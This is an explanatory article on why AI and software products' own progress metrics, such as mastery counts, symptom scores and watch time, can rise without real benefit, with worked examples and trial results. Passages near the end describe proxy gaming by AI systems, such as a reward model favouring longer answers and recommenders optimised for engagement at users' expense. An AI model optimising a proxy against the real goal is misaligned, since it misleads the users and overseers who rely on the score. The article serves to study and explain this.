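# When an AI system's own progress metrics are the only evidence that it works

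## What is a system's own progress metric, and what would count as independent evidence?

Many digital products measure their own success. Learning software counts the skills pupils have mastered, health apps track users' symptom scores, and video services add up the hours people watch. These figures are in-product metrics, which a system or its maker computes about users from the product's own logs, tests or questionnaires. An in-product metric is usually a proxy, a quantity people measure in place of the one that matters because it is cheaper or quicker to get. An independent outcome is a result that matters to the user and that an outside party has measured with an instrument the maker does not control. Independent outcomes can take months to collect, while in-product metrics arrive every day at almost no cost, so a school or a patient may have only the in-product metrics to judge by.

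### A maths program, a therapy platform and a video service

Khan Academy, a nonprofit that supplies maths exercises to US school districts, moves each student through four levels on every skill: attempted, familiar, proficient and mastered. Weiss (2026), in *Kristen's Corner Winter 2026*, interviewed its chief learning officer, Kristen DiCerbo, who points districts to the number of skills that students bring to proficient. While her staff pilot a new version of the site, they monitor the share of students who bring at least two skills a week to that level and try to raise it. A student or a parent would rather know whether the student can do the maths with the program closed, on a test the school sets or in next year's course. DiCerbo, too, wants providers to show that learning on the platform carries over to other assessments.

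BetterHelp, which connects clients with human therapists online, announced in September 2026 that 78 percent of clients with elevated depression symptoms who met its analysis criteria had improved within 12 weeks. The figure is based on the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, where higher is worse. BetterHelp (2026) included US members who started at 10 or more and filled in the form at least twice within the 12 weeks. It counted a drop of any size as improvement, so the 78 percent includes someone who went from 18 to 17. The analysis excluded anyone who filled in the form once and left. BetterHelp's *Client outcomes*, a page for customers, gives the same number with those conditions in a footnote. A client would want to know whether therapy will leave them less depressed than they would have been anyway, and whether the change will last.

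Netflix members watched more than 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, a record for a half-year. Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2025* (2025) called watch time "our best indicator of member happiness". A year later, *What We Watched the First Half of 2026* (2026) described engagement as covering the quality of the experience as well as the hours, although the viewing figures it gave were still hours and views. (Engagement generally means recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits.) A viewer would want evenings that still seem well spent the next morning, but total hours don't distinguish those from evenings when the next episode started by itself.

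### Five kinds of in-product metric

In-product metrics differ mainly in where the raw data come from. The simplest is usage, measured in minutes, active days, messages or hours. The maker's servers log it automatically, so it covers every user without a survey. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 305 users of Ash, a therapy chatbot from the company Slingshot AI, and reported an average of 9.02 hours of use, spread over 18 separate days. In schools, usage is often turned into a yes-or-no measure of dosage, meaning whether a student uses the product as much as its maker recommends. Khan Academy recommends at least 30 minutes a week, according to Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem*.

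Performance inside the product is measured by users' answers to the product's own tasks. The software marks the answers, then applies a mastery rule to decide whether the user has learned a skill. On ASSISTments, a maths platform with over 50,000 students a year, the rule is three correct answers in a row, according to *The impacts of learning analytics and A/B testing research*. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) used the same rule in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a trial on NUMI, a platform that exists to test AI tutoring. The trial's public registration, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* in the AEA RCT Registry, lists progress through the activity as an outcome taken from platform logs. Khan Academy also uses a finer measure. When a student answers a question with help from Khanmigo, its AI tutor, staff check whether the student gets the next question on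 that skill right without it.

Satisfaction is what users report about the product or the session, such as stars, likes or willingness to recommend. The maker writes the question, chooses when to ask it and averages the replies. BetterHelp's rating of 4.8 out of 5 comes from clients still in treatment who chose to answer. It averages responses rather than people, so a client who rates every session is counted once per session. The press release describes the 4.8 as a rating of the client's relationship with the therapist, while the customer page labels it an average session rating.

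Self-reported improvement also comes from users' answers, but the app asks users about their own condition repeatedly, and the maker computes the change. The wording often comes from a respected source outside the company, as with the PHQ-9 and its seven-question counterpart for anxiety, the GAD-7. The maker still decides whom to ask, when to ask them, whom to leave out of the total, and who sees the answers. Ash presents its questionnaires as part of the experience, an aid to reflection and tracking progress. BetterHelp's *Building Trust Through Responsible, Measurement-Based Care at Scale* explains that clients and therapists both see the scores as a graph. That may well help the therapy, but it means clients fill in the form knowing that their therapist will see the scores.

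The remaining kind is the predicted outcome, where a statistical model fills in a result that nobody has observed yet. In a 2021 account of its recommender, YouTube described asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counting only videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewings never get a rating, so the company trained a model to predict what each viewer would have answered, and held back some real answers to check the predictions. Similarly, NWEA's *Projected Proficiency Summary Report* (2026) for Alaska projects how students will do on the state's spring test from their results on NWEA's MAP Growth, a test that districts give several times a year. The state test can later prove that projection wrong, whereas most of YouTube's predictions never get a survey answer to be checked against.

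### Why adaptive systems are a special case

An adaptive system is software that changes what it shows each user according to that user's earlier behaviour. The metric used to judge such a system is often also used to decide what it shows. YouTube's recommender first relied on clicks. By 2011 the company had noticed that people clicked on videos they did not go on to watch, and in 2012 it added watch time to the signals. Views immediately fell by 20 percent. Judged by views, the change had failed, but the company kept it because it had come to trust a different measure. Survey answers also became an input, and a current YouTube help page lists them, along with watch time, among the things the recommender learns from. A viewer's rating is therefore both evidence of how well the recommender works and part of the data it learns from.

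Education is moving the same way. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a measurement suite for ChatGPT in which one set of models finds "learning moments" in students' conversations, another grades them, and a third follows the same learner over months. The suite can also use exam scores from schools, and ChatGPT itself delivers standard third-party tests of skills such as memory and critical thinking. OpenAI plans to use the results to improve its models. That is reasonable engineering, but once developers have tuned a system to raise a score, a rise in that score is weaker evidence that the system works.

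The other difficulty is that users of an adaptive system do not all face the same task. The Hechinger Report covered an AI tutor, developed by a doctoral student at the Wharton School, that fits the difficulty of practice problems to each student. If such a program aims to keep everyone at about 80 percent correct and succeeds, its accuracy figure will be near 80 percent for strong and weak students alike, in both September and May, however much they have learned. Counts of skills have a milder form of the problem. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a Tennessee trial of Khanmigo in which the software placed each student according to an earlier test score, so one student's ten proficient skills may differ from another's. A YouTube director quoted in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* said that the weights behind its recommender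 also differ between people, and for the same person from one moment to the next.

### Three senses of "independent"

A study may be called independent because of its instrument, its evaluator or its comparison group. An independent instrument is a test, questionnaire or record that the maker neither wrote nor administers. An independent evaluator is a person or team, neither paid nor controlled by the maker, who designs the study, analyses the data and decides what to publish. An independent comparison group is made up of similar people who did not get the product, where neither the maker nor the people in the study decided who would get it.

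A study can have one of these and lack the others. In *What Is the Impact of Learning a Skill on Khan Academy?*, Yamkovenko and Weatherholtz used an outside test, MAP Growth, but they were Khan Academy researchers and compared students with themselves in earlier years. Outside researchers have published dozens of analyses of ASSISTments data, but much of that data is the platform's own record of right and wrong answers.

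| Evidence | Instrument | Evaluator | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetterHelp, 2025 client data | Partly: standard forms, collected on the platform | No | No |
| Hull and colleagues, Ash | Partly: standard forms, collected in the app | Partly: two of four authors work for the maker | No |
| Yamkovenko and Weatherholtz, Khan Academy | Yes | No | Partly: the same students a year or more earlier |
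| Outside analyses of ASSISTments logs | No | Yes | Varies |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues, NUMI | No: questions matched to the platform's exercises | No: the research project's own platform | Yes |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Khanmigo | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table simplifies how independent some of these measures are. In the Khanmigo trial, the school district gave the MAP test to all students, whichever program they used, which makes it about as independent as a test gets. But Khan Academy's software imports MAP scores and organises practice around the test's four content areas. A gain on a second test would be stronger evidence. The researchers have registered Tennessee's state exam for that purpose, but the results are not yet available.

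An evaluator's independence can also be partial. Khan states in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that the organisation had no part in designing or running the trial, which was funded by foundations and research councils. The researchers did need Khan Academy's help with accounts and its usage logs. Oreopoulos also wrote *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026), a study of over 200,000 students, with two Khan Academy researchers. Some dependence of this sort is hard to avoid. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with self-driving cars. The operator holds the fullest records of mileage and failures, so the party best placed to evaluate the system also has a stake in the result. The Khanmigo trial partly avoids this problem because the test scores came from the district, but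 its findings on how much students practised and how they used the AI tutor still rely on Khan Academy's logs.

### Comparison groups, randomised trials and the size of an effect

A comparison group is used to estimate what would have happened without the product, and its make-up determines which question a study answers. In *Multiple Studies Show Khan Academy Drives Learning Gains*, Grimaldi gives the most prominence to a trial of about 5,500 students in India, which had the largest gain on his list. The comparison schools also had Khan Academy, but they didn't have a person in charge of the computer lab who kept usage at around an hour a week. The gain therefore estimates what the supervision added, and the trial doesn't show how much the software would help a school that didn't already have it.

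Yamkovenko and Weatherholtz compared students with their own earlier years, which controls for anything about a student that stays fixed but not for what changes. A student who grows keener on maths in the second year may both practise more and score higher, and the higher score will then look like an effect of the practice.

A randomised trial deals with this by assigning the product at random, so that apart from the product, the groups differ only by chance. Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each of 18 middle schools to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their remedial maths sessions. The other grades kept their usual teaching, which in most schools already included other practice software. The trial compared the combination of Khan Academy and Khanmigo with usual remedial lessons, so it cannot isolate the effect of the AI tutor.

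Randomisation protects the comparison only if the analysis keeps everyone in their assigned group. The intention-to-treat effect does this by averaging over everyone assigned the product, whether or not they used it. In the Tennessee schools, students leave remedial maths once they reach proficiency, and by spring 2026 about 40 percent of the sample had left. Dropping them would have discarded the students who had responded best. When Oreopoulos and Low checked the students still in the sessions, they found that the Khanmigo group had started the term 0.09 standard deviations behind the control group, about twice the gap in the full sample. They therefore kept the leavers in the analysis and accepted that this would dilute the estimate.

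The standard deviation (SD) is the usual spread of scores in a group, and researchers use it as a common unit for results from different tests:

effect in SD = (average score with the product − average score without it) ÷ SD

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 SD moves a student from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. Oreopoulos and Low found an intention-to-treat effect of 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, which moves that student to roughly the 53rd. Their estimate for a full year of active participation, which Khan prefers to use as a reference point, is 0.14 SD, or about the 56th percentile. One-to-one human tutoring averages around 0.3 SD in the research they cite. In a randomised study of ChatGPT's study mode with over 300 college students, OpenAI reported microeconomics scores about 15 percent higher in relative terms and no distinguishable gain in neuroscience.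 That 15 percent can't be compared with the Tennessee result without knowing the spread of the scores.

Reporting results in standard deviations can also make an effect look larger than it is. Hull and colleagues report that depression scores among Ash users had fallen by 0.93 SD at the ten-week follow-up, more than ten times the Khanmigo effect of 0.08 SD. But the Ash figure compares one group's scores before and after, so it includes any change that would have happened without the chatbot. Oreopoulos and Low calculated the Khanmigo effect by subtracting the progress that students in the control grades made over the same period.

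## How can the metric rise when the outcome does not?

An in-product metric can improve for at least six reasons even when the product has not helped the user. One is that the user would have improved anyway, as may be the case with Ash. None of these reasons requires anyone to cheat, and several can affect one product at once. The examples below are invented and use round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

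### Help that ends when the program closes

Teaching software helps students while it tests them, and its log often records the answers they reached with that help. Suppose Maya can solve five of ten types of equation on her own, and hints lead her to the right answer on four of the others. The app shows 90 percent correct, but she gets 50 percent on a paper test the following week. If the company then writes a better hint for the tenth type, her score in the app rises to 100 percent while her test score stays at 50 percent.

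Maya can also learn from a hint, in which case her test score rises too. But the logged answer looks the same whether the hint taught her the method or did the hard step for her. Khan Academy's check on whether a student gets the next question right unaided helps distinguish the two, but it only measures what the student can do immediately after the help.

Help can raise the metric while lowering the outcome. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), described by Oreopoulos and colleagues, high-school students practised maths with OpenAI's GPT-4, with a guard-railed tutor built on it, or with no AI. Both AI groups did better in practice. On a later exam without AI, students who had used plain GPT-4 did worse than those who had practised without AI, while the guard-railed group showed no clear gain or loss. Judged by practice scores alone, plain GPT-4 would have wrongly looked better than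 no AI.

### Three in a row by luck

A mastery rule such as three correct answers in a row often puts no limit on how many times a student may try. Suppose Sam is right half the time on a certain kind of problem and never improves. His chance of getting three particular questions right is 1 in 8. But over ten questions, 520 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers contain three right answers in a row, so he has about a 51 percent chance of meeting the mastery rule. Over 20 questions, the chance is about 79 percent.

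The 520 comes from subtracting the patterns that never have three right answers in a row from the 1,024 possible patterns. Each pattern without such a run ends in a wrong answer followed by zero, one or two right answers, so the number of them at any length is the sum of the numbers at the previous three lengths. There are 7 for three questions, 13 for four, 24 for five and so on up to 504 for ten, which leaves 520.

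A student who is right 90 percent of the time has a 99.5 percent chance of passing within ten tries. So the rule separates strong students from weak ones, but less well as the number of tries grows. In a class where half the students are like Sam and half are right 90 percent of the time, about a third of the students who pass within ten tries are like Sam. With 20 tries, that share rises to 44 percent. A reminder that gets students to keep trying will raise the count of mastered skills even if nobody learns anything.

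Real students do learn something from 20 attempts, so luck rarely explains all of their success. Luck is still a reason to be cautious about results like the one from NUMI, where requiring students to answer three in a row correctly before moving on raised the share who did so by 28.7 percentage points, with no clear gain on a test a week later.

### People who sign up at their worst

A symptom score reflects both a person's usual state and the week they are having. People tend to look for help in a bad week, and the next week is usually better. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People picked for an extreme score tend to score closer to average the next time, even without treatment.

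Invented example: a population averages 8 on a symptom scale where higher is worse, and the people who enrol in an app average 15. The test-retest correlation, which measures how closely people's first and second scores agree, is 0.7. If the population as a whole stays the same, then

expected second score = 8 + 0.7 × (15 − 8) = 12.9

The users' average score has improved by 2.1 points with no treatment. The app's results would look better whenever the company recruited sicker people. If its new users averaged 20, for example, their average score would improve by 3.6 points, again with no treatment.

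The effect is even larger when the metric counts the people who improved. Suppose the scores are whole numbers that roughly follow a bell curve with an SD of 5. About two-thirds of the people who start at exactly 15 will then have a lower second score, and a rule that counts any drop as improvement will count them all. BetterHelp's 78 percent combines such a rule with a minimum starting score, so some of it must be regression to the mean, though we can't tell how much from these invented numbers.

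### People who stop answering

Invented example: 1,000 people start using an app, and 300 of them fill in the last questionnaire. Those 300 have improved by 6 points on average, and the company reports a 6-point improvement. If the other 700 did not change, the true average is

(300 × 6 + 700 × 0) ÷ 1,000 = 1.8 points

If the 700 got worse by 1 point each, the average improvement for the whole group is 1.1 points, and if they got worse by about 2.6 points each, it is zero. It could also be more than 6, because some people quit an app when they feel well again. The company can't tell from its data which of these is right, because the 700 did not answer.

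Dropout can also make the metric rise over time. Say that 200 of the 300 had improved by 8 points and 100 by only 2. The company redesigns the app, and those 100 find the new version tiresome and stop filling in the form. The reported improvement goes from 6 points to 8, although nobody's symptoms have changed.

### People who would have improved anyway

The keenest students are often the first to try a new program, and they would have done well without it. Suppose a school has 100 keen students, who gain 10 points over the year, and 100 others, who gain 4, and an app that has no effect on anyone. If 80 of the keen students and 20 of the others use the app, its users gain 8.8 points on average, while the students who don't use it gain 5.2.

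average gain of users = (80 × 10 + 20 × 4) ÷ 100 = 8.8

average gain of non-users = (20 × 10 + 80 × 4) ÷ 100 = 5.2

The users score 3.6 points higher than the comparison group on a test that the school may have written and marked. Even with an outside test and a comparison group, the difference is entirely due to who chose to use the app.

### A change in what counts

The last mechanism is probably very common. Somebody changes the definition of the metric, or the questions get easier, and the new figure goes on the same chart as the old one. Suppose an app used to count a skill as learned when a student got at least four out of five questions right, and now requires at least three. A student who answers 60 percent of questions correctly used to pass 34 percent of the time and now passes 68 percent of the time. Dropping the hardest questions from the pool has much the same effect, and a company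 may do that for good reasons, such as student complaints that they were badly worded.

A total can also rise because the system has more users, even if the average user does less. If 1,000 students master ten skills each in one year, and 2,000 students master eight each in the next, the total rises from 10,000 to 16,000. Lin and colleagues similarly point out that a driverless car company whose cars drive more miles will report more crashes, so a crash count means little without the mileage. California has also changed what companies testing such cars must report, so counts from before and after the change don't measure the same thing.

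The same log can show high or low use, depending on how use is defined. In the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, Oreopoulos and Low found that 96 percent of students had tried the AI tutor at least once. The median student, however, messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17 percent of the sessions where they got something wrong. All three figures are correct measures of use, but a press release would probably lead with the 96 percent.

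### When a company chooses by the metric

A metric can affect the product as well as mislead the people who read it, because companies use metrics to decide what to build. They make several versions of a product, try each on some of the users, and keep the one that scores best. Each choice may then favour whatever raises the metric most easily, which may not be what helps users.

A small model makes this precise. For each candidate version, let

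M = G + B

where M is the change in the metric compared with the current product, G is the real gain in the outcome, and B is the gain in the metric alone. B includes everything in the six mechanisms above, as well as plain sampling noise from a short test. Assume that across all the versions the company might try, G and B average zero and are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and any relation between them is a straight line. The company sees only M. The real gain it should expect from a version that scored M is

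expected G = M × Cov(G, M) ÷ Var(M)

Var(M) is the variance of M, its SD squared, and Cov(G, M) is the covariance, which is positive when G and M tend to rise together. Write r for the correlation between G and B. If G has an SD of 1 and B an SD of 2, the multiplier is

(1 + 2r) ÷ (5 + 4r)

| Correlation of G and B | Multiplier | Expected real gain when M = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
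| −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.6 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −0.33 | −1.7 |

With no correlation, a fifth of the measured gain is real. This is regression to the mean again, with versions of the product in place of people, because the version that scored best probably had a large B. A company that tries ten such versions and keeps the best should expect M to be about 3.4, of which 0.7 is real. If it tries 100, it should expect 5.6, of which 1.1 is real. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) includes a version of the same calculation, in which the real gain and the waste grow in fixed proportion as the number of candidates increases. More testing does help users in that case, but the metric overstates the help by a growing amount.

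At a correlation of −0.5, the metric carries no information about the real gain, so the company would do just as well picking a version at random. Below −0.5, versions that score well are harmful on average, and higher scores predict more harm. The company could not detect this from its own figures, because M goes up each time.

In general, the multiplier reaches zero when the correlation equals −(SD of G) ÷ (SD of B). If B varies less than G, the correlation would have to be below −1, which is impossible, so choosing by the metric always helps on average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves a result of this kind. When the goal varies more than the discrepancy between goal and metric, pushing the metric up without limit also pushes the goal up without limit, whatever the correlation. The paper calls this case benign, although the metric can't be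 used to tell good from better among the very top scorers.

### Why the correlation might be negative

Some changes raise the metric and hurt the outcome. Showing the answer sooner raises accuracy in the app but leaves the student less to work out. Autoplaying the next episode adds hours that the viewer may regret. More generally, a product has only so much of the user's time and attention, so spending more of it on the things the metric counts leaves less for the things it doesn't.

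*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives the example of a recommender system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but includes only the first two in the metric. The four share a fixed budget, with the sum of their squares capped at 100. Optimising the metric raises their total value at first, but the total then levels off and falls. When the metric reaches its maximum, the whole budget goes to the two measured items, at about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1. Giving each of the four items 5 would have made 20. A company that ran early tests on this system would have seen the metric and the total rise together, and would have had no reason to expect the later fall.

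A very small gain in a metric can come with a large loss for users. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows each user two items at a time. Popular items please everyone moderately, while niche items please a small share of users a great deal and disappoint the rest. The platform gets the most engagement by never showing niche items, so it never finds out which users would have loved them. An alternative policy starts with one item of each kind and stops showing niche items if the user's choices suggest that they are a poor match. In the paper's main example, this policy gets 0.12 percent less engagement but gives users 53 percent more value. A platform that switched from it to the engagement-maximising policy would therefore raise its metric by about a tenth of a percent, while its users would lose about a third of the value they were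 getting. This is a theoretical result, and its size depends on a few users caring a great deal about niche items. Still, the mechanism seems realistic, because a metric can't capture how much users would value items that the system never shows them.

The metric can also fall when the outcome improves. A version that sets harder practice problems may teach more but lower the share of correct answers, so that G is 1 and B is −2. The metric then falls by 1, and the company drops a version that would have helped. YouTube would likewise have dropped its switch to watch time if it had looked only at views.

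The model also assumes bell curves, which is fairly optimistic. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same equation with G and B independent, but varies their shapes. In one case, G has a ceiling and B follows an exponential distribution, which produces large values more often than a bell curve does. Selecting for higher M then raises the real gain for a while, but the gain levels off while M keeps rising. If extreme values of B are more common still, as under a power law, the highest scores come from a few freak values of B. Selecting for the very highest M can then make the outcome worse, even though G and B are independent. In software, these freak values might come from a bug that counts every click twice, or a handful of accounts that leave videos running all night.

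### Goodhart, Campbell and four kinds of failure

Economists and social scientists described this problem long before recommender systems existed. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, said that a pattern seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once officials try to use it for control. The more famous wording, that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

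Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programs, proposed a similar law at about the same time, possibly earlier. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor.

In the model, Goodhart's collapse is a fall in the multiplier. Once staff know which figure matters, they find more ways to move it that are unrelated to the outcome, and the spread of B grows. If its SD doubles from 2 to 4, with no correlation, the multiplier falls from 0.2 to about 0.06. Campbell's second claim is that the outcome can also suffer, because effort put into B is diverted from useful work.

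Campbell described a school experiment in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors gave individual instruction on special machines, but an outside evaluator found that they were also teaching the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell also mentioned rumours of programs that took only the pupils who scored lowest on a first test, so that their scores would rise through regression to the mean. In another of his examples, an employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, and the staff concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place. He still thought that achievement tests could be good indicators under normal teaching, when nobody was aiming at the score.

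*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into four kinds by what breaks the link between the metric and the goal.

Regressional failure happens because any imperfect metric contains noise, and selecting for the metric also selects for the noise. In a simple model, Manheim and Garrabrant treat the metric as the goal plus normally distributed error, which is the uncorrelated row of the table above. Sam's lucky streak and the users who enrol in a bad week are also examples. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and suggests that this kind of failure seems the easiest to beat, since one can discount the score. That works if one knows how much to discount it, but to find the 0.2, a company has to measure the real outcome for at least some of its versions.

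Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship to the outcome no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than their makers designed them for. A school might likewise find that students who master two skills a week do better on its exam than those who master one, but it can infer very little from this about a student who clicks through 40 a week.

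Causal failure happens when someone changes the metric by means that do not affect the goal. Maya's hints and a new pass mark are both examples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives another from language models, where developers train one model to score another's answers. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long. If the scoring model learns to use length as a sign of quality, choosing answers by its scores produces longer answers that are no better.

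Adversarial failure needs a second party with its own goals, like the Texarkana contractors. Whether a failure is adversarial or causal depends on who is optimising. Manheim and Garrabrant class a teacher who changes grades to meet her own target as a causal case, and one who does it to meet someone else's target as an adversarial case. Students can also be the second party, since one who has to get three correct answers in a row before lunch has good reason to look for a quick way to do it.

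Dropout and self-selection don't fit neatly into any of the four. They distort the average by changing who is counted in it, and they inflate a metric even if nobody is trying to raise it. They become Goodhart effects once a company uses the distorted figure to choose between versions, as with the redesign that drove away the 100 least improved users.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, explains that a correlation between a proxy and a goal in past data does not show that maximising the proxy is safe, and that people should test the proxy under the same optimisation pressure they mean to apply. But stronger optimisation does not always reduce the real outcome. The effect depends on the measure, the choices available and the setting. In the table above, the metric is still a useful guide in three rows out of five, but a company can't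 tell from M alone which row it is in.

### What a comparison group removes

A randomised comparison group deals with several of the six mechanisms at once. If chance decides who gets the symptom app, both groups contain people who signed up in a bad week and drift back towards the average, so the 2.1 points appear in both groups and cancel in the comparison. Keen students are split about equally between the groups. A change to the pass mark affects both groups, provided that the company applies the same rule to each.

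Dropout is a harder problem. Randomisation makes the groups alike at the start, but they stop being alike if different kinds of people leave the app group than leave the control group. The remedy is to collect outcome data for everyone, including those who left, as the Tennessee researchers did with the school district's own test.

| Mechanism | Does a randomised comparison group remove it? | Does an outside test alone remove it? |
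|---|---|---|
| Help inside the product | No | Yes, if students take it without the help |
| Mastery by luck | Only if both groups get the same number of tries | Mostly, if the test has a fixed length |
| Regression to the mean | Yes | No |
| Dropout | Only if the study follows everyone up | Only if everyone takes it |
| Self-selection | Yes | No |
| Changed definition or difficulty | Yes, if both groups get the same version | Yes, if the test stays the same |

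A comparison group can't repair an instrument that the product itself inflates. With random assignment, the average difference between the groups is

difference in M = difference in G + difference in B

A randomised trial can show that a product raised the metric, but the product can do that without improving the outcome. Suppose a company randomly gives 1,000 students either an app with hints or the same app without them. The students with hints get 90 percent of the questions in the app right, and the others get 50 percent. The trial is properly randomised and the hints raise scores in the app by 40 points, but both groups get 50 percent on a paper test. Repeating the trial with 100,000 students would give a more precise estimate of the same 40-point effect.

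Questionnaires can have this fault too. If an app encourages people to describe their feelings in milder words, its users may report lower scores than the control group while feeling just as bad. It is hard to know whether that happens in practice, but a control group would not rule it out.

An outside instrument without a comparison group fails in the opposite way. Suppose a clinic's interviewer had assessed the people who enrolled in the invented symptom app with an average score of 15, replacing the app's own form, and the interview had the same average and test-retest correlation. The users would still have "improved" by 2.1 points, even though the company had no part in the measurement.

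## Do scores inside learning software match what students can do without it?

In March 2026, about 7,000 middle-school students in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, spent a maths lesson practising on NUMI. Oreopoulos and colleagues required a random half of them to meet the mastery rule, three correct answers in a row, before moving on. Among students without the AI tutor, the rule raised the share who got three in a row from 30 to 58 percent. But those who practised under the rule did no better than the rest on a short test a week later.

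### What the mastery rule and the AI tutor each changed

The software also randomly assigned whether each student got the AI tutor and which of two topics they practised. Sixth-graders, for example, worked on either fraction division or percentages. After a wrong answer, the tutor named the likely misconception and went through the solution, asking a question at each step. Students without the tutor saw a worked solution instead.

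The test had four questions, two on the topic the student had practised and two on the other topic. The unpractised topic serves as a check because a student who is good at maths, or who tries harder on the day, should do better on both. Subtracting the unpractised score from the practised score leaves roughly what the practice added. Students were assigned a topic at random, so it doesn't matter if one topic is harder. Students with neither the AI tutor nor the mastery rule got 39 percent of the practised questions right and 34 percent of the unpractised ones, so practice added about 5 percentage points.

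If practising fractions also makes students better at percentages, the subtraction in this check removes some real learning. The difference between two scores is also noisier than either score, and a four-question test is already noisy.

| Effect on | Mastery rule (students without AI) | AI tutor (students under the mastery rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions completed, first exercise | +4.6 | −2.9 |
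| Correct answers, first exercise | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| Share reaching three in a row, first exercise | +28.7 points | −1.5 points |
| Minutes spent, first exercise | +6.7 | +1.2 |
| A week later: practised questions right, out of 2 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| A week later: practised minus unpractised, out of 2 | −0.01 | +0.03 |

A company that relied on the three-in-a-row measure would have kept the mastery rule and dropped the AI tutor. On the test, the tutor looks slightly better than the rule, although none of the four test figures is clearly different from zero.

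NUMI's logs may help explain why the mastery rule achieved so little. The rule led students to do 4.6 more questions, but they got only 1.2 more right, or about 27 percent of the extra ones. Students who were free to move on got 43 percent right. Most of the extra practice probably came from students who kept getting the questions wrong, and some of them may have eventually met the rule by luck. The rule also left less time in the lesson for other work, and only 56 percent of students under it started the second exercise, compared with 78 percent of the others.

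Still, the trial doesn't prove that the rule had no effect on learning. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a loss of about 0.08 questions to a gain of about 0.06. Practice without the rule produced a gain of 0.11 questions, so the rule could have increased that gain by about half.

Among students who practised under the rule without AI, 45 percent of those who reached three in a row answered the matching question correctly a week later, compared with 26 percent of those who didn't. Students who reached three in a row did better, but the randomised comparison does not support the conclusion that getting more students to that point will raise test scores. Even among these students, who had met the mastery rule, more than half got the same type of question wrong after a week.

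The most encouraging result for the AI tutor comes from that same question, which 40.2 percent of students with the tutor got right under the mastery rule, compared with 37.0 percent of those without. Both groups scored 34 percent on the equivalent question from the unpractised topic, as we would expect if the tutor had helped students learn the topic they practised. The p-value for the 3.2-point gap is 0.065, so a tutor with no effect would produce a gap at least this large in about one trial in 15.

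The main outcome the researchers named in the AEA RCT Registry was instead the practised-minus-unpractised difference over all four questions. On that measure, the tutor's gain was 0.026 questions, with a standard error of 0.034. They submitted the entry on 9 April 2026, six days after the last test. They concentrate on the first exercise because the tutor slowed students down, so fewer reached the second. That is a sensible reason, but having several outcomes to choose from makes it easier to find a promising one. The lead author, Philip Oreopoulos, was also cautious, speaking of "at least some hints that it has some positive value" in FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*.

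### A redesign that recorded more mastery

Software can also record more mastery because its makers have added skills to the list it tracks. MathTutor is an intelligent tutoring system, a program that breaks a subject into small skills and uses a student's answers to estimate how well the student knows each one. Lyu, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a Data-Driven Redesign Process for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, searched MathTutor's old logs for skills that the program had been lumping together. Reading a point off a graph, for example, is harder when the point falls between the labelled grid lines, so they made that a separate skill and wrote practice problems for it.

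They then tried the original and redesigned versions on 123 students in five US middle schools. Each student used both versions, in random order, for three short sessions each, and took tests before, between and after using them, with all hints switched off. Students mastered an estimated 7.61 skills on average with the redesigned version and 6.03 with the original, based on a statistical model of the logs. Test scores rose by 20 percentage points with the redesigned version and by 21 with the original.

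The redesigned version had five more skills, but the estimated mastery per skill was almost the same in both, at 0.68 and 0.66. Dividing the totals by these averages suggests students practised about 11 skills instead of 9. The two extra skills would account for roughly four-fifths of the increase in recorded mastery, even if students knew each skill no better than before.

The increase may still be real. The final test had no questions on reading between grid lines, so students may have learned something it didn't measure. They also had only six sessions to cover four units. But they spent about 23 percent more active time in the redesigned version, and one might have expected a larger test gain from that alone. The study can't show whether the new skills were worth having, because only the program's own records cover all of them.

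### Practice with AI, exams without it

Much of the current interest in this question comes from a trial by Bastani and colleagues, which tested GPT-4 tutors with about 1,000 high-school students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that students who practised with plain GPT-4 did 48 percent better in practice than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on the later exam. The tutor with guardrails raised practice scores even more but had no clear effect on exam scores.

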